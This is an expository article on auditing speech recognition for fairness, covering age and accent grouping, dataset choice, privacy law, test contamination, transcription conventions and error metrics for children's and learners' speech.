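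Two audits' results for preschoolers could differ by several points just because one group is a year older on average. Single-year age bands make sense up to about age seven, while wider bands are usually enough for teenagers. Many existing datasets don't give ages this precisely. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues, who reviewed 220 speech datasets, warn that coarse age groups can leave young children under-represented without anyone noticing.

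### Non-native children

Speakers can belong to several groups at once, and few studies report results for combinations such as non-native children. JASMIN has such a group, but its label is misleading. Feng and colleagues describe the 53 speakers as non-native children aged 7 to 16, while *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* describes them as non-native teenagers aged 11 to 18.

The choice of comparison group depends on which description of the non-native children's ages is right. On read speech in the 2021 audit, the gap was 19.8 points between them and native children, and 36.7 points between them and native teenagers. If they were aged 11 to 18, the teenagers are the better match and the larger figure is more accurate. Having no young children in the group would also help explain why its error rate was so close to the non-native adults'.

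Even with accurate ages, young non-native children are hard to compare with other speakers. A six-year-old who started Dutch at four has had two years of it, while a native six-year-old has had six. Any difference in recognition accuracy between them could come from accent or from less practice. Recording when each child started learning the language, as well as their age, would at least let an auditor compare children with similar amounts of exposure.

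### Grouping speakers without labels

Some researchers replace categories with a continuous score for accent strength. Kim and colleagues base theirs on Whisper's uncertainty. Whisper assigns a probability to each piece of text, and the score is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so a higher score means less certainty. Native English speakers scored 0.90, while three collections of non-native English averaged 1.03 (ALLSSTAR), 1.51 (L2-ARCTIC) and 1.80 (Svarah). Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability is about 41% at a score of 0.90 and 17% at 1.80.

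The ranking agrees with a separate test that used software to identify the language of each recording. The software recognized 93% of the ALLSSTAR clips as English, but only 57% of those from L2-ARCTIC and 14% of those from Svarah. Most of the wrong answers were the speaker's first language or a related or neighbouring one. This suggests that the score at least partly reflects accent.

The score has two drawbacks, though. First, noise or unusual vocabulary can also make Whisper uncertain, so differences between collections don't purely reflect accent. Second, the score measures distance from the speech Whisper handles best, so it gives Indian English the "strongest" accent of the three, a ranking listeners in Delhi would find odd. Using it to explain Whisper's own errors would also be circular, because a model tends to be uncertain where it is wrong.

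Clustering lets software find the groups. Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried this in *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2022), using recordings from Amazon's voice assistant. A neural network converted each speaker's wake word, the word that activates the device, into a list of numbers, with similar voices getting similar lists. An algorithm then sorted the speakers into 50 clusters. The team ranked the clusters by the recognizer's confidence in its own output and treated the lowest five as the disadvantaged group.

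For comparison, they also formed a group from ZIP codes where one census category, which they did not name, made up at least 75% of residents. WER in the ZIP-code group was 41.7% higher than for everyone else, and the group covered 0.8% of the data. WER in the voice clusters was 65.0% higher, and they covered 10% of the data. Clustering thus found a larger gap in a larger group, though the two figures come from different recordings. The way the team chose the groups also produced some of each gap. They picked the voice clusters in which the recognizer was least confident, and they picked the census category for its large gap. A stricter test would pick the groups using one set of recordings and measure the gap on another.

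Clustering does not identify the people affected. Dheram and colleagues did not analyze who was in the worst clusters, so they couldn't say whether these contained children, second-language speakers or people with colds. Without that information, nobody knows whom to recruit for better training data. Privacy rules may also prevent the analysis. *Improving Fairness and Robustness in End-to-End Speech Recognition through unsupervised clustering* (2023) describes a project whose developers were not allowed to use ZIP codes or these voice summaries.

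In *Discovering Bias in Dutch Automatic Speech Recognition*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft, Jones (2024) tried to keep the clusters understandable by using features such as pitch, vowel sounds and articulation rate (speech sounds per second, excluding pauses). She sorted 300 JASMIN speakers into five clusters and tested five models. On read speech, clustering by articulation rate revealed gaps about as large as those between demographic groups. With a small Whisper model, WER rose from 28.8% in the fastest cluster to 64.3% in the slowest. The other four clusters averaged 21.0 points above the best one, compared with 21.1 points for demographic groups. But in human-machine speech, the gaps between clusters were smaller than those between demographic groups for every set of features.

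The native children also varied widely across the clusters. Six of the 71 fell in the fastest cluster and 26 in the two slowest, where WER was above 55%. Slow articulation may not be the cause of the high WER, since children who struggle with reading may both read slowly and make more mistakes.

### What wrong labels do to a gap

When auditors don't know speakers' true groups, they may infer them from a postcode, a name or the sound of a voice. Suppose an audit covers 100 native and 100 non-native speakers who all say the same number of words, and the true WERs are 10% and 30% respectively.

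| Labels | WER of "native" group | WER of "non-native" group | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| 25 people from each group swapped at random | 15% | 25% | 10 points |
| 25 non-native speakers with a WER of 18% counted as native | 11.6% | 34% | 22.4 points |

Random labelling mistakes make the groups more alike, which shrinks the measured gap. If *a* and *b* are the shares of wrongly labelled people in the two groups, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − *a* − *b*). With a true gap of 20 points and a quarter of the people in each group wrongly labelled, the measured gap is 20 × (1 − 0.25 − 0.25), or 10 points.

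In the last row, the mistakes are systematic because the auditor sorted people by ear and counted non-native speakers with mild accents as native. The recognizer makes fewer errors on mild accents than on strong ones, so the remaining "non-native" group has an unusually high WER and the measured gap is too large.

Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, prove a general version of this for health care software, where analysts often infer patients' race from their surname and neighbourhood. The distortion depends on how mistakes in the labels relate to the software's mistakes, as well as on how many labels are wrong. An auditor can't calculate it without knowing the true groups. They propose a sensitivity analysis, in which the auditor assumes a range of plausible labelling errors, both for the people the software got wrong and for those it got right, recalculates the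 gap for each, and reports the range. The formulas are for yes-or-no outcomes, so they fit a measure such as the share of unusable transcripts more directly than WER.

Dheram and colleagues had this problem with their ZIP codes. When they trained a classifier to recognize the disadvantaged group by its speech, it assigned only 40% of the recordings from those ZIP codes to the group. The speech recognizer's WER was 41.7% higher for those ZIP codes than for everyone else. If the recognizer handled the other 60% of the recordings as well as everyone else's speech, its WER on the 40% would be about twice the rate for everyone else. This estimate is rough because the classifier was trained on the same imperfect ZIP-code labels and assigned a recording to the group only when its confidence was at least 75%.

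### Fine or coarse groups

Narrower groups describe people better, but each contains fewer speakers. Three age bands, two genders, four first languages and three proficiency levels make 72 combinations. Recruiting ten speakers for each would take 720 people, more than twice as many as in the Dutch part of JASMIN, and with only ten speakers per group, chance can still distort the results.

Broad groups have more speakers, but their error rate depends on the mix of speakers in them. Suppose a recognizer has a WER of 10% for German speakers of English and 30% for Vietnamese speakers. With the same system, a "non-native" group that is three-quarters German will have a WER of 15%, and one that is three-quarters Vietnamese will have 25%. Aksënova and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to calculate a rate for each group and then weight it by the number of speakers in that group. If the weights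 reflect the people who will use the system, and not just those who were recorded, the overall rate depends much less on recruitment.

An auditor can ask about exact age, first language, age of learning and place of upbringing in a few minutes. Anyone can combine these details into broader groups later, but they can rarely recover a child's exact age from a label such as "7 to 16".

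## Choosing speakers and recordings

A test set is the collection of recordings an auditor runs the recognizer on. If two groups of speakers in it differ in what they say, or in their microphones, rooms or background noise, the measured gap reflects those differences as well as differences in the speakers themselves.

*Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary test set in which 1 in 20 men but only 1 in 100 women have Parkinson's disease, which makes speech harder to recognize. The recognizer would look worse for men partly because of the disease. Researchers can correct for this by comparing men and women who are alike in health, age and any other traits they recorded.

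The same guide suggests a check for unrecorded differences between speakers. Voices change little in middle age, so a recognizer should do about equally well on people of 40 and people of 50. Meta's Fair-Speech collection fails this check. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Whisper large-v2 had a WER of 7.5% for speakers aged 31 to 45 and 3.7% for those aged 46 to 65. Herron and colleagues, using other models, also found an unusually high WER for the 31-to-45 group. The age differences disappeared when they compared only speakers of the same gender, ethnicity, first language and income group, so the cause was probably the mix of people in each age group.

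### Rooms and microphones

In *Recording Speech of Children, Non-Natives and Elderly People for HLT Applications* (2008), Cucchiarini, Driesen and colleagues describe making JASMIN to extend the Spoken Dutch Corpus (CGN), the adult native speech on which Feng's group trained its systems. They aimed for about 12 minutes of speech from each speaker in JASMIN's five groups, half of it reading and half talking to a computer. They recorded in schools and retirement homes with one model of microphone, and could not always avoid noise and echo.

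Comparing groups within JASMIN is safer than comparing JASMIN with CGN. Feng and colleagues warn that the two collections' recording conditions may not overlap, which could raise error rates on JASMIN for reasons unrelated to the speakers. The material also differs. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* compares about 30 hours of reading from JASMIN with 0.45 hours of broadcast news from CGN, its adult baseline for read speech.

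In JASMIN's dialogues, a hidden operator could make the computer respond as if it had misunderstood, because the makers wanted to record the hesitation, shouting and muttering that follow. The speaker's microphone also picked up the computer's voice from the loudspeakers, and if a recognizer transcribes it, the extra words may count as insertions. In the test set for *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, native teenagers supplied less than a minute of dialogue each on average, compared with about four minutes for non-native adults.

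Common Voice has far more speakers, but Mozilla has much less control over how they record. The English part of *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) contains about 3,766 hours from 99,724 people, who read short sentences aloud on their own devices. If volunteers who report one accent tend to have worse microphones or noisier homes, auditors will attribute the resulting errors to the accent. Ginjala and colleagues tested Whisper large-v3 on Common Voice and found a WER of 13.4% for speakers in their twenties and 7.4% for those in their forties. Differences between adult voices alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

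Volunteers also vote on whether each clip is good enough to use. Salsman raised the concern, in *Bias against accented speech from voting instead of transcribing*, that voters would reject accented clips. The project replied that voters are meant to judge recording quality, not accent. But if they do reject clips they find hard to understand, tests on the remaining clips will understate the gap between groups.

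Recording quality shouldn't always be equalized across groups, though. Herron and colleagues removed the noisiest Fair-Speech recordings before comparing groups, but noted that low-income speakers are more likely to have noisy ones. If these speakers also have noisier surroundings or older phones in daily life, a voice assistant will fail them more often in everyday use. Noise levels should therefore be matched when an audit measures how the recognizer responds to voices, but left as they are when it measures what users experience.

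### The same words or their own

Identical prompts remove most differences in word choice, grammar and hesitation between speakers, so they hide part of the gap that children and learners would meet when they use the software. If an adult and a child both read *the dog went under the table*, differences in word choice and grammar can't affect the result. If they describe a picture instead, the child might say *and the doggy, um, he goed under*, which contains a filler, a restart and a verb form that rarely appears in adult speech. Learners who choose their own words also pause to search for them and produce unusual word orders.

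Reading doesn't isolate the voice completely, because children and learners may stumble over the text. In JASMIN, children therefore read passages from a nine-level school reading scheme, and non-native speakers read passages from a Dutch course, at the two lowest proficiency levels. This kept the task manageable, but the groups read different words, so the gaps measured on JASMIN's read speech include some effect of the text.

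Speakers in Fair-Speech were given the same topics but did not read the same sentences. Veliche and colleagues, who made the collection, asked 593 paid adults in the United States to word their own commands in response to prompts, such as how they would search for a song or make plans with friends. They avoided set text because people pause differently when reading and may mispronounce unfamiliar names. Word choice could therefore explain part of any gap in WER in Fair-Speech, including the gaps by ethnicity and first language. Ginjala and colleagues mistakenly write that the speakers all read the same sentences, and conclude that differences in WER must come from the sound or the model.

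When people speak freely, an auditor can still check whether one group's sentences were harder. Koenecke's team did this with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. For children and learners, the most informative design has each person both read aloud and speak freely, in the same room and with the same microphone. If the reading texts were comparable, a gap that appears only in free speech suggests a difference in wording or speaking style.

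### Crossing the groups

Matching speakers on several characteristics at once leaves very few people to compare. The table shows JASMIN's native speakers by age and region, with the number of girls or women first and boys or men second. The first four regions are in the Netherlands.

| Speakers | West | Transitional | North | South | Flanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 0, 0 | 15, 14 | 11, 11 | 9, 11 | 23, 19 |
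| Teenagers | 9, 11 | 2, 2 | 10, 10 | 10, 9 | 22, 21 |
| Older adults | 13, 5 | 9, 8 | 13, 4 | 10, 6 | 21, 16 |

The recordings include no children from the West, so nobody can compare children and teenagers from that region. When the Dutch teenagers in the 2021 audit are grouped by sex and region, the highest WER on read speech is 26.3%, for a group of two boys from the transitional region.

Splitting the non-native adults by sex and proficiency leaves similarly small cells, and adding first language would probably leave many with a single person.

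Herron and colleagues estimate that detecting a gap of 10 percentage points takes about 35 speakers per group, if speakers' WERs within a group have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 points. Their formula gives 35 for a test that allows for a gap in either direction, and about 28 for the one-sided test they describe. Detecting a 5-point gap takes four times as many speakers, about 140 per group. Recording more speech from the same people helps only a little, because it doesn't make them more typical of their group.

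All five of JASMIN's groups in the Netherlands have at least 45 people. When the groups are split by sex, only native girls (35), native boys (36) and older women (45) still have at least 35, and no cell in the table has that many. Recruiters for a new collection can plan for small cells. *FairLENS* (2024), on speech recognition for law enforcement, describes a collection of more than 2,300 participants designed to balance combinations of characteristics as well as single ones. Researchers using an existing collection may have no option but to merge small cells.

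### Collections of children's English

English has several collections of children's speech, but they cover different ages and tasks.

| Collection | Children | Speech | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyST | 1,371 pupils, aged about 8 to 11 | Conversations with a virtual science tutor | 393 hours, about half transcribed |
| OGI Kids | 1,100, from kindergarten to grade 10 | Reading, plus some free speech | 50 to 80 hours, depending on the parts used |
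| CMU Kids | 76, aged 6 to 11 | Sentences read aloud | 9 hours |
| CHILDES-Aligned | Aged 6 months to 14 years | Everyday conversations with adults | 413 hours |
| DrivenData's training set for pasketti-word | More than 3,600 | Mixed sources | 372 hours |

MyST is useful for testing recognition of conversational speech, but *Kid-Whisper* (2023) notes that the corpus doesn't give each child's age or gender, so an auditor can't use it to compare boys with girls, or eight-year-olds with ten-year-olds. In OGI Kids, each session of free speech begins with the alphabet and includes a one-minute monologue, according to *FT-Boosted SV* (2025), so even the free speech is quite unlike a conversation.

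None of these collections includes a group of adults who did the same task in the same setting. Researchers usually compare them with audiobooks or another adult test set, which has the same weakness as comparing JASMIN with broadcast news. Recording even 40 teachers or parents with the children's equipment would give a better baseline.

Researchers often clean these collections with a speech recognizer. For MyST, *Comparing Unsupervised and Supervised Semantic Speech Tokens* (2025) follows earlier work in discarding every clip on which Whisper's WER is above 50%. Cleaning makes sense because some transcripts are wrong and some children spoke too close to the microphone. But a high WER can also mean that the recognizer failed on a correctly transcribed clip, and an audit should count those failures.

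Filtering test recordings can change word error rate (WER) by as much as a gap between groups. In *Adapting Whisper for Lightweight and Efficient Automatic Speech Recognition of Children* (2025), filtering reduced MyST's test recordings from 28.0 to 23.7 hours and Whisper large-v2's WER from 19.7% to 13.0%. Assuming words were spread evenly over the hours, the WER on the discarded recordings was about 57%. These figures don't show how much of that error came from faulty transcripts.

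CHILDES is a large archive of conversations between children and adults, but many of its time markers are too unreliable for cutting the recordings into clips. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CHILDES-Aligned*, used four recognizers to locate each utterance and released 413 hours of clips. They also released a 283-hour version for training that excludes clips where a recognizer's insertions or deletions exceeded a quarter of the reference words. The larger version is the better starting point for an audit, although it also leaves out recordings that all the recognizers failed to transcribe.

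A person should listen to the suspicious clips before anyone throws them out. If that is too expensive, the auditor can apply the same filter to every group and report the gap before and after filtering, along with the share of each group's speech that the filter removed.

### Who is missing

Recordings of very young children are scarce outside CHILDES, and half the clips in its larger version are shorter than 2.3 seconds. Recordings of beginners in a second language are also scarce. JASMIN's non-native adults came mainly through language schools, so people who had not enrolled in a course had little chance of taking part. Collections of non-native children's speech can have even fewer speakers. *Children's Speech Recognition through Discrete Token Enhancement* (2024) uses a collection of non-native children's English from 20 bilingual speakers of Telugu and English aged 8 to 12.

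Schools and parents also influence which children are recorded. The JASMIN team planned to reach pupils through educational research institutes, but the institutes gave priority to their own projects, and many schools had little time for outside research. Children whose school or parents refuse are left out of the results, and they may differ from those who take part.

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues found that data is also sparse for people with disabilities. This shortage especially matters for children with speech disorders, because developers propose speech screening as one use of children's speech recognition. DrivenData publishes its models' results by speech pathology, so readers can look for a gap that an average over all children would hide.

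Most languages have no suitable recordings. Mozilla's *Release live* (2025) lists 289 languages in Common Voice, out of more than 7,000 worldwide. Total hours can also overstate coverage. For Mbum, a language of Cameroon, Mozilla lists 10 hours of speech from seven people. An audit using these recordings could measure how well a system recognizes those seven people, but could reveal little about differences between groups.

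### Consent and privacy

All the speakers in Fair-Speech are adults who explicitly consented to the use of their recordings in research. Children's recordings are harder to collect and share. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to companies whose online services are aimed at children under 13, or that know such children use them. A recording of a child's voice counts as personal information, so these companies normally need a parent's verifiable consent to collect it. They can record a spoken request without consent if they delete the recording immediately after responding.

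Amended rules under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), with a compliance deadline of April 2026, make it harder to reuse recordings that companies collect from children. Companies need a parent's separate consent to share a child's data with others unless the sharing is integral to the service, and the Federal Trade Commission has said that sharing data to train AI is not integral. Companies also can't keep the data indefinitely. COPPA generally doesn't cover a university that records pupils in a classroom, but federally funded research usually requires a parent's permission and the child's agreement, if the child is old enough to give it.

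The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers universities as well as companies. A recording is personal data if someone could identify the child from it, and collecting it requires a legal basis, such as consent. When an online service relies on consent, a parent must give it for children under 16, though countries can lower that age to 13. The Netherlands uses 16 and Belgium 13, so a single online study of Dutch speech could face two age limits. Data on health and ethnic origin has extra protection, so stricter rules apply to auditors who want to label speech disorders or compare ethnic groups.

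Under the GDPR, people can withdraw their consent, but a withdrawal is hard to honour once many laboratories have downloaded a collection. Zheng and colleagues note that many collections of children's speech remain private. DrivenData had audio too sensitive to share with the entrants in its competition, so it used that audio only to retrain the winning models itself. Auditors can similarly keep recordings on their own computers and ask developers to send their models for testing.

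### Recordings a model may have seen before

A private test set also helps prevent contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test recordings. Contamination makes the model's WER lower than it would be for new speakers. The gap between adults and children will look too large if the training data includes only the adults' test recordings, and too small if it includes only the children's.

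Most of the collections in this section may have been used to train the models being tested. Mozilla offers Common Voice for both training and testing, and one of the three models that Herron and colleagues tested had extra training on its English recordings. JASMIN is available for download and is part of the Dutch Open Speech Recognition Benchmark. *Kid-Whisper* states that, to its authors' knowledge, Whisper's training data did not include MyST, but outsiders can't confirm this. Developers of models for children's speech also tend to train on the public recordings available, which leaves fewer for testing.

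Contamination can involve text alone. Common Voice takes some sentences from Wikipedia, which is also standard training material for large language models. A recognizer built on such a model may have been trained on a sentence but not on the recording of it. Ginjala and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that this did not drive their results, but neither is convincing. The first is that gaps between Black and White speakers persisted, but those results come from Fair-Speech, where speakers worded their own commands, so they don't address contamination in Common Voice. The second is that these recognizers kept their advantage when parts of the audio were silenced, a task the team argues memorized text can't help with. But a model that had memorized the sentence would be especially good at filling in the silenced parts.

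An auditor can instead use silenced audio to test whether a model has memorized text. The auditor silences a word that can't be guessed from the rest of the sentence, such as a surname, and checks whether the model outputs it anyway. If the model does this much more often for the public test sentences than for newly written ones, that is strong evidence of contamination.

New recordings can also help show whether a model was trained on the test data. Suppose one model has a WER of 8% on an old public collection and 15% on new recordings of similar people doing the same task, while a second model has 14% and 15%. The models do equally well on the new recordings, so the first model's large advantage on the old ones suggests that it was trained on them. Common Voice is a cheap source of newer speech because it keeps growing. Mozilla says version 26.0 added 598 hours across its languages. Clips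 recorded after a model's release can't have been in its training data, although the same sentences and speakers may have been.

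## Writing the reference transcripts and counting errors

Two careful transcribers will produce nearly the same reference transcript for a fluent adult reading aloud. But if a four-year-old asks for *pasketti*, one may write *pasketti* and the other *spaghetti*. A recognizer's output of *spaghetti* then counts as an error only against the first transcript.

### Verbatim and corrected references

Suppose a child says *I want, um, I want more pasketti*. A verbatim reference keeps the hesitation, the restart and the word *pasketti*. A corrected reference contains only the sentence the child meant to say, *I want more spaghetti*. The table gives the WER of two possible outputs against each reference.

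| Output | Verbatim reference (7 words) | Corrected reference (4 words) |
|---|---|---|
| I want more spaghetti | 3 deletions, 1 substitution: 57% | 0% |
| I want um I want more pasketti | 0% | 3 insertions, 1 substitution: 100% |

Many projects mix the two styles. DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti*, the contest that led to the pasketti-word model, required transcripts of the intended word. In a forum thread, *Clarification on rules*, a contestant called adengit asked whether this meant changing *pasketti* to *spaghetti* but keeping grammatical mistakes such as *goed*. The organizers confirmed this, but warned that labels varied because the recordings came from sources with different rules. A second track required transcripts of the sounds themselves. As Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz explain in *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti*, a child's "eye doh-noh" was transcribed as *I don't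 know* in the first track and in phonetic symbols in the second.

The choice between verbatim and corrected references matters for adults too. In *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) compared the two for the same recordings. The references differed from each other by 3.7% WER on TED talks and 12.1% on meetings. Whisper's WER on the talks was 5.7% with one reference and 7.3% with the other. Young children and language learners presumably hesitate and restart more than TED speakers, so the choice of reference could easily change their WER by more than 1.6 points, which would also change the measured gap between groups.

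Transcribers can avoid choosing between the spoken and the intended word by recording both. ISIP's *Transcription Conventions*, an older set of rules, puts them side by side, as in *[splace/space]*. Software can then produce either reference transcript from the same file.

### When transcribers treat groups differently

Inconsistent transcription distorts an audit most when the style differs between the groups being compared. One member of Feng and colleagues' team noticed this in JASMIN, where transcribers seemed to correct children's slips towards what the child should have said but transcribed non-native adults more literally, including their restarts. A broken-off word is usually missing from a recognizer's vocabulary, so the literal transcripts make the adults' error rate look higher. Feng and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal and give no figures.

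In the 2021 audit, WER on read speech was 35.3% for native children and 56.9% for non-native adults. Transcribers' leniency may well have enlarged this gap, but it is unlikely to have created most of it. Each restart kept in a reference adds one word and at most one error, so restarts alone could explain the gap only if transcribers had kept about 50 more of them per 100 words for the adults. Spelling a mispronounced word as spoken can add an error without lengthening the reference, but explaining the gap this way would still take about 22 more such spellings per 100 words for the adults.

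In the JASMIN read speech that Lathouwers and colleagues used, the human transcript differs from the prompt in 53.5% of the children's utterances, so the transcribers didn't correct everything the children said. The same few people could retranscribe a random sample from both groups under one set of written rules, and an auditor could then recalculate the gap to see whether differences in transcription had affected it.

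### How well people transcribe children

Even with clear rules, people mishear children. For a bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Comparing Human Listeners and Dutch ASR on Transcribing Child Speech*, Huisman (2026) had 20 native Dutch adults transcribe 40 JASMIN utterances by children aged 7 to 11. Measured against JASMIN's transcripts, the listeners' WER was 17.6%, compared with 12.8% for a Google system and 18.5% for a system trained on Dutch adult speech. None of these differences was statistically significant. Parents did no better than other listeners (18.0% versus 17.2%).

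This doesn't mean that recognizers have caught up with professional transcribers, because the listeners heard each clip only once, as in a conversation. In a pilot, one person's WER fell from 20.4% after a single hearing to 13.7% after up to three, though by then the clips were familiar. Huisman also removed clips with loud noise or non-existent words, which would have excluded *pasketti*. Human listeners may have a bigger advantage in messier recordings. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) found that when two people talk at once, recognizers often transcribe only the louder one, while human annotators usually transcribe both.

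Huisman's figures compare listeners with a reference rather than with each other. The best Dutch evidence on disagreement between annotators comes from DART, the noisy recordings of children learning to read. Two people judged whether the child in each recording had read the prompt correctly. Both found a mistake in 45.4% of the recordings, and at least one did in 53.9%, so they disagreed about roughly one recording in twelve.

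Written guidelines help, but some recordings remain hard to transcribe. In *AusKidTalk*, Szalay, Nan and colleagues (2026) had nine annotators correct machine transcripts by hand for an Australian collection of children telling stories. Of the 25 check tasks the annotators submitted, 15 gave consistent results, and a single difficult recording caused most of the failures. Correcting three and a half minutes of speech took about 40 minutes. Starting from a machine transcript saves time, but any mistake the annotator overlooks becomes part of the reference and favours the recognizer that made it.

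### Normalization

Before scoring, software usually converts the reference and the output to a common format, a step called normalization. Without it, *it's twenty-one* and *it is 21* would count as different even though they mean the same thing. Whisper's English normalizer, which many studies use, lowercases the text, writes numbers as digits and expands contractions. In an example from Mintlify, a documentation site, *can't* becomes *can not* and *it's* becomes *it is*.

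These rules can change a score unexpectedly. In one recording from the DrivenData contest, a child said *firetruck* and a model's output was scored as *why do not you wear*, for a WER of 500%. The model almost certainly produced *why don't you wear*. Expanding the contraction added a fifth word, which raised the WER by 100 percentage points.

Normalization can also favour one group. In *Finetuning ASR Models for Child Voices*, The Learning Agency deleted children's false starts from the references because Whisper doesn't transcribe them. Suppose children make ten false starts per 100 words, adults make one, and a recognizer omits them all. If the references include false starts, these omissions raise the children's WER by up to about 9 points and the adults' by about 1. Deleting false starts from the references could therefore shrink the gap by 8 points without improving the recognizer. Deleting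 them is reasonable for captions, where readers don't want them, but not for a reading test that counts them.

A normalizer that handles only standard spelling variants can inflate error rates for speakers of non-standard varieties. One child in Huisman's experiment said *me vader me broer en me moeder*, using the colloquial *me* for *mijn* ("my"). A listener who understood perfectly but typed *mijn* each time would have a WER of 43%. The listeners' average on this sentence was 36.4%, one of the highest in the experiment, and spelling differences may account for much of it.

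Some teams adapt the text normalization rules to their speakers. Zheng and colleagues added rules to Whisper's normalizer to preserve what children actually said in the CHILDES recordings. They also dropped every training clip containing speech that the transcriber had marked as unintelligible. Filtering a test set this way would make it too easy.

### Recovering a word or keeping a mistake

The right reference transcript depends on what the software is for. A voice assistant should respond to *play the pasketti song* as if the child had said *spaghetti*, but a reading tutor has to detect the mistake, so its reference should record it.

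A reading tutor can have a low WER and still miss every mistake a child makes. If a child misreads 5 words in 100, a program that ignores the audio and always returns the text on the page has a WER of 5% but finds none of the mistakes. *Prompting Whisper for Improved Verbatim Transcription and End-to-end Miscue Detection* (2025) used a naive baseline of this kind. Its transcripts were accurate where readers made few mistakes, but it could not detect any mistakes.

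Language learners' mistakes are just as easy to lose in an average. Michot, Hürlimann and colleagues (2024), in *Error-preserving Automatic Speech Recognition of Young English Learners' Language*, recorded 85 hours of English from Swiss schoolchildren in grades 4 to 6. Annotators marked mistakes in grammar, word choice and pronunciation, along with German words, which came to about 3% of all words. A recognizer could correct every one of them and lose only about 3 points of WER. The team therefore also calculated an error rate for the marked words alone:

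(S + D) / N

Here N is the number of marked words in the reference, S is the number of those the recognizer replaced, and D is the number it left out. A lower value means the recognizer preserved more of the learners' mistakes. To keep marked words intact, the team changed Whisper's normalizer to leave contractions alone. A model with extra training on the children's own speech preserved far more mistakes than the seven general models they tested.

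A tutor can also fail by reporting mistakes the reader didn't make. Gao, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Further Fine-tuning Wav2vec2.0 in Low Resource Settings*, adapted a model to Dutch children's reading and reached a WER of 10.9%. The model found 83% of the reading mistakes (its recall), but only 35% of the mistakes it reported were real (its precision). F1, which combines the two and is high only when both are, was 49 out of 100.

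*PEDBench* (Shi, Rackauckas and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 speech models on mispronounced sounds. Its software compares the dictionary pronunciation of the text, the sounds an annotator heard, and the sounds the model output. A model gets credit only if it detects the mistake and identifies the sound the speaker made instead.

On recordings of bilingual children aged 3 to 7, nearly all of single words, the best F1 without extra training was 59.5, from a model for young children's speech sounds described in *BabAR* (Lavechin, Bergelson and Levy, 2026). About half of its reports were false alarms or named the wrong sound. Other models reached a best score of 63.8 after extra training, partly on synthetic speech with deliberate mistakes.

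Precision fell sharply when the models had more speech to check. Shi and colleagues planted one mistake in each synthetic word, sentence and passage. Microsoft's pronunciation service identified about 80% of the mistakes at every length, but its precision fell from 71% for words to 7% for passages, or about 13 false corrections for every right one. The service wrongly flags up to a tenth of correct sounds, and a passage contains many correct sounds but only one mistake.

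The benchmark also has a clear case of silent correction. On English read by non-native adults, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash had the lowest phoneme error rate (PER) of any model, 20.5%, but accepted 72% of the mispronounced sounds as correct. An adapted Qwen model had a PER of 28.5% but accepted only 36%. An auditor choosing between them by PER would have picked Gemini, although the Qwen model would have suited a tutor better because it caught more mispronunciations.

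Some of these failures come from the references. When trained annotators transcribed 100 of the non-native adults' recordings again, their F1 against the original annotations was 42.3, compared with 34.3 for the best model. On 100 of the CMU Kids recordings, the annotators scored 66.2, and the best model scored 54.6 on the full collection. To reduce disagreement in their own collection of child speech, Shi and colleagues kept only the recordings that two annotators had transcribed identically. This makes the references more reliable but removes ambiguous pronunciations, so models might do worse on ordinary child speech.

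### Machine transcripts that need no checking

Since hand transcription is slow, Lathouwers and colleagues looked for machine transcripts that people could accept without listening. Their rule, which works for read speech, is to accept a recognizer's output if it matches the prompt exactly. They reason that the recognizer is unlikely to produce the whole prompt by accident if the child read something else.

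| | JASMIN | DART |
|---|---|---|
| Utterances | 1,550 | 2,343 |
| Accepted | 651 (42.0%) | 424 (18.1%) |
| Accepted and correct (precision) | 640 (98.3%) | 421 (99.3%) |
| Share of correctly read utterances accepted (recall) | 88.9% | 32.9% |

These figures are for a medium-sized Whisper model with extra training on children's speech. With the unadapted Whisper large-v2, precision on JASMIN was only 80.1%. In the other fifth of the accepted utterances, the human transcript recorded a misreading, but Whisper output the prompt anyway. The rule is therefore safe only with a recognizer that doesn't correct the child's reading mistakes.

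It saves work, but the accepted utterances can't serve as a test set on their own. They contain only correct readings, and almost by definition the recognizer made no errors on them. Groups with more reading mistakes or higher recognition error rates would also contribute fewer accepted utterances. An auditor still needs people to transcribe the rest, and should check a sample of the accepted transcripts in each group.

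### Alternatives to word error rate

| Measure | What it counts | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | Wrong, missing and extra words | Captions, dictation | A near miss counts as much as nonsense |
| Character error rate | The same, for letters and spaces | Compound words, languages written without spaces | One letter can change the meaning |
| Utterance error rate | Utterances with at least one error | Short commands, single words | Penalizes long utterances |
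| Phoneme error rate | Wrong, missing and extra speech sounds | Pronunciation, speech screening | Needs phonetic transcripts, on which people disagree |
| Content loss rate | Intended words missing from the output | Hesitant speakers whose meaning matters | Ignores extra words |

Character error rate gives partial credit for words that are partly right. If the reference is *spaghetti* and the output is *pasketti*, WER is 100%, but character error rate is 33%, because correcting the output takes three edits and the reference has nine letters. If a recognizer splits the Dutch compound *duikplank* ("diving board") in two, WER is 200%, but character error rate is 11%, because the added space is the only character error.

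Word error rate (WER) and character error rate can rank systems differently. On the JASMIN children's reading, Whisper large-v2 had a lower WER than a Dutch wav2vec2 model but a higher character error rate, 9.3% against 8.4%. One likely reason is that wav2vec2 spells out what it detects, so its wrong words tend to resemble the right ones, whereas Whisper may substitute a different word or drop several.

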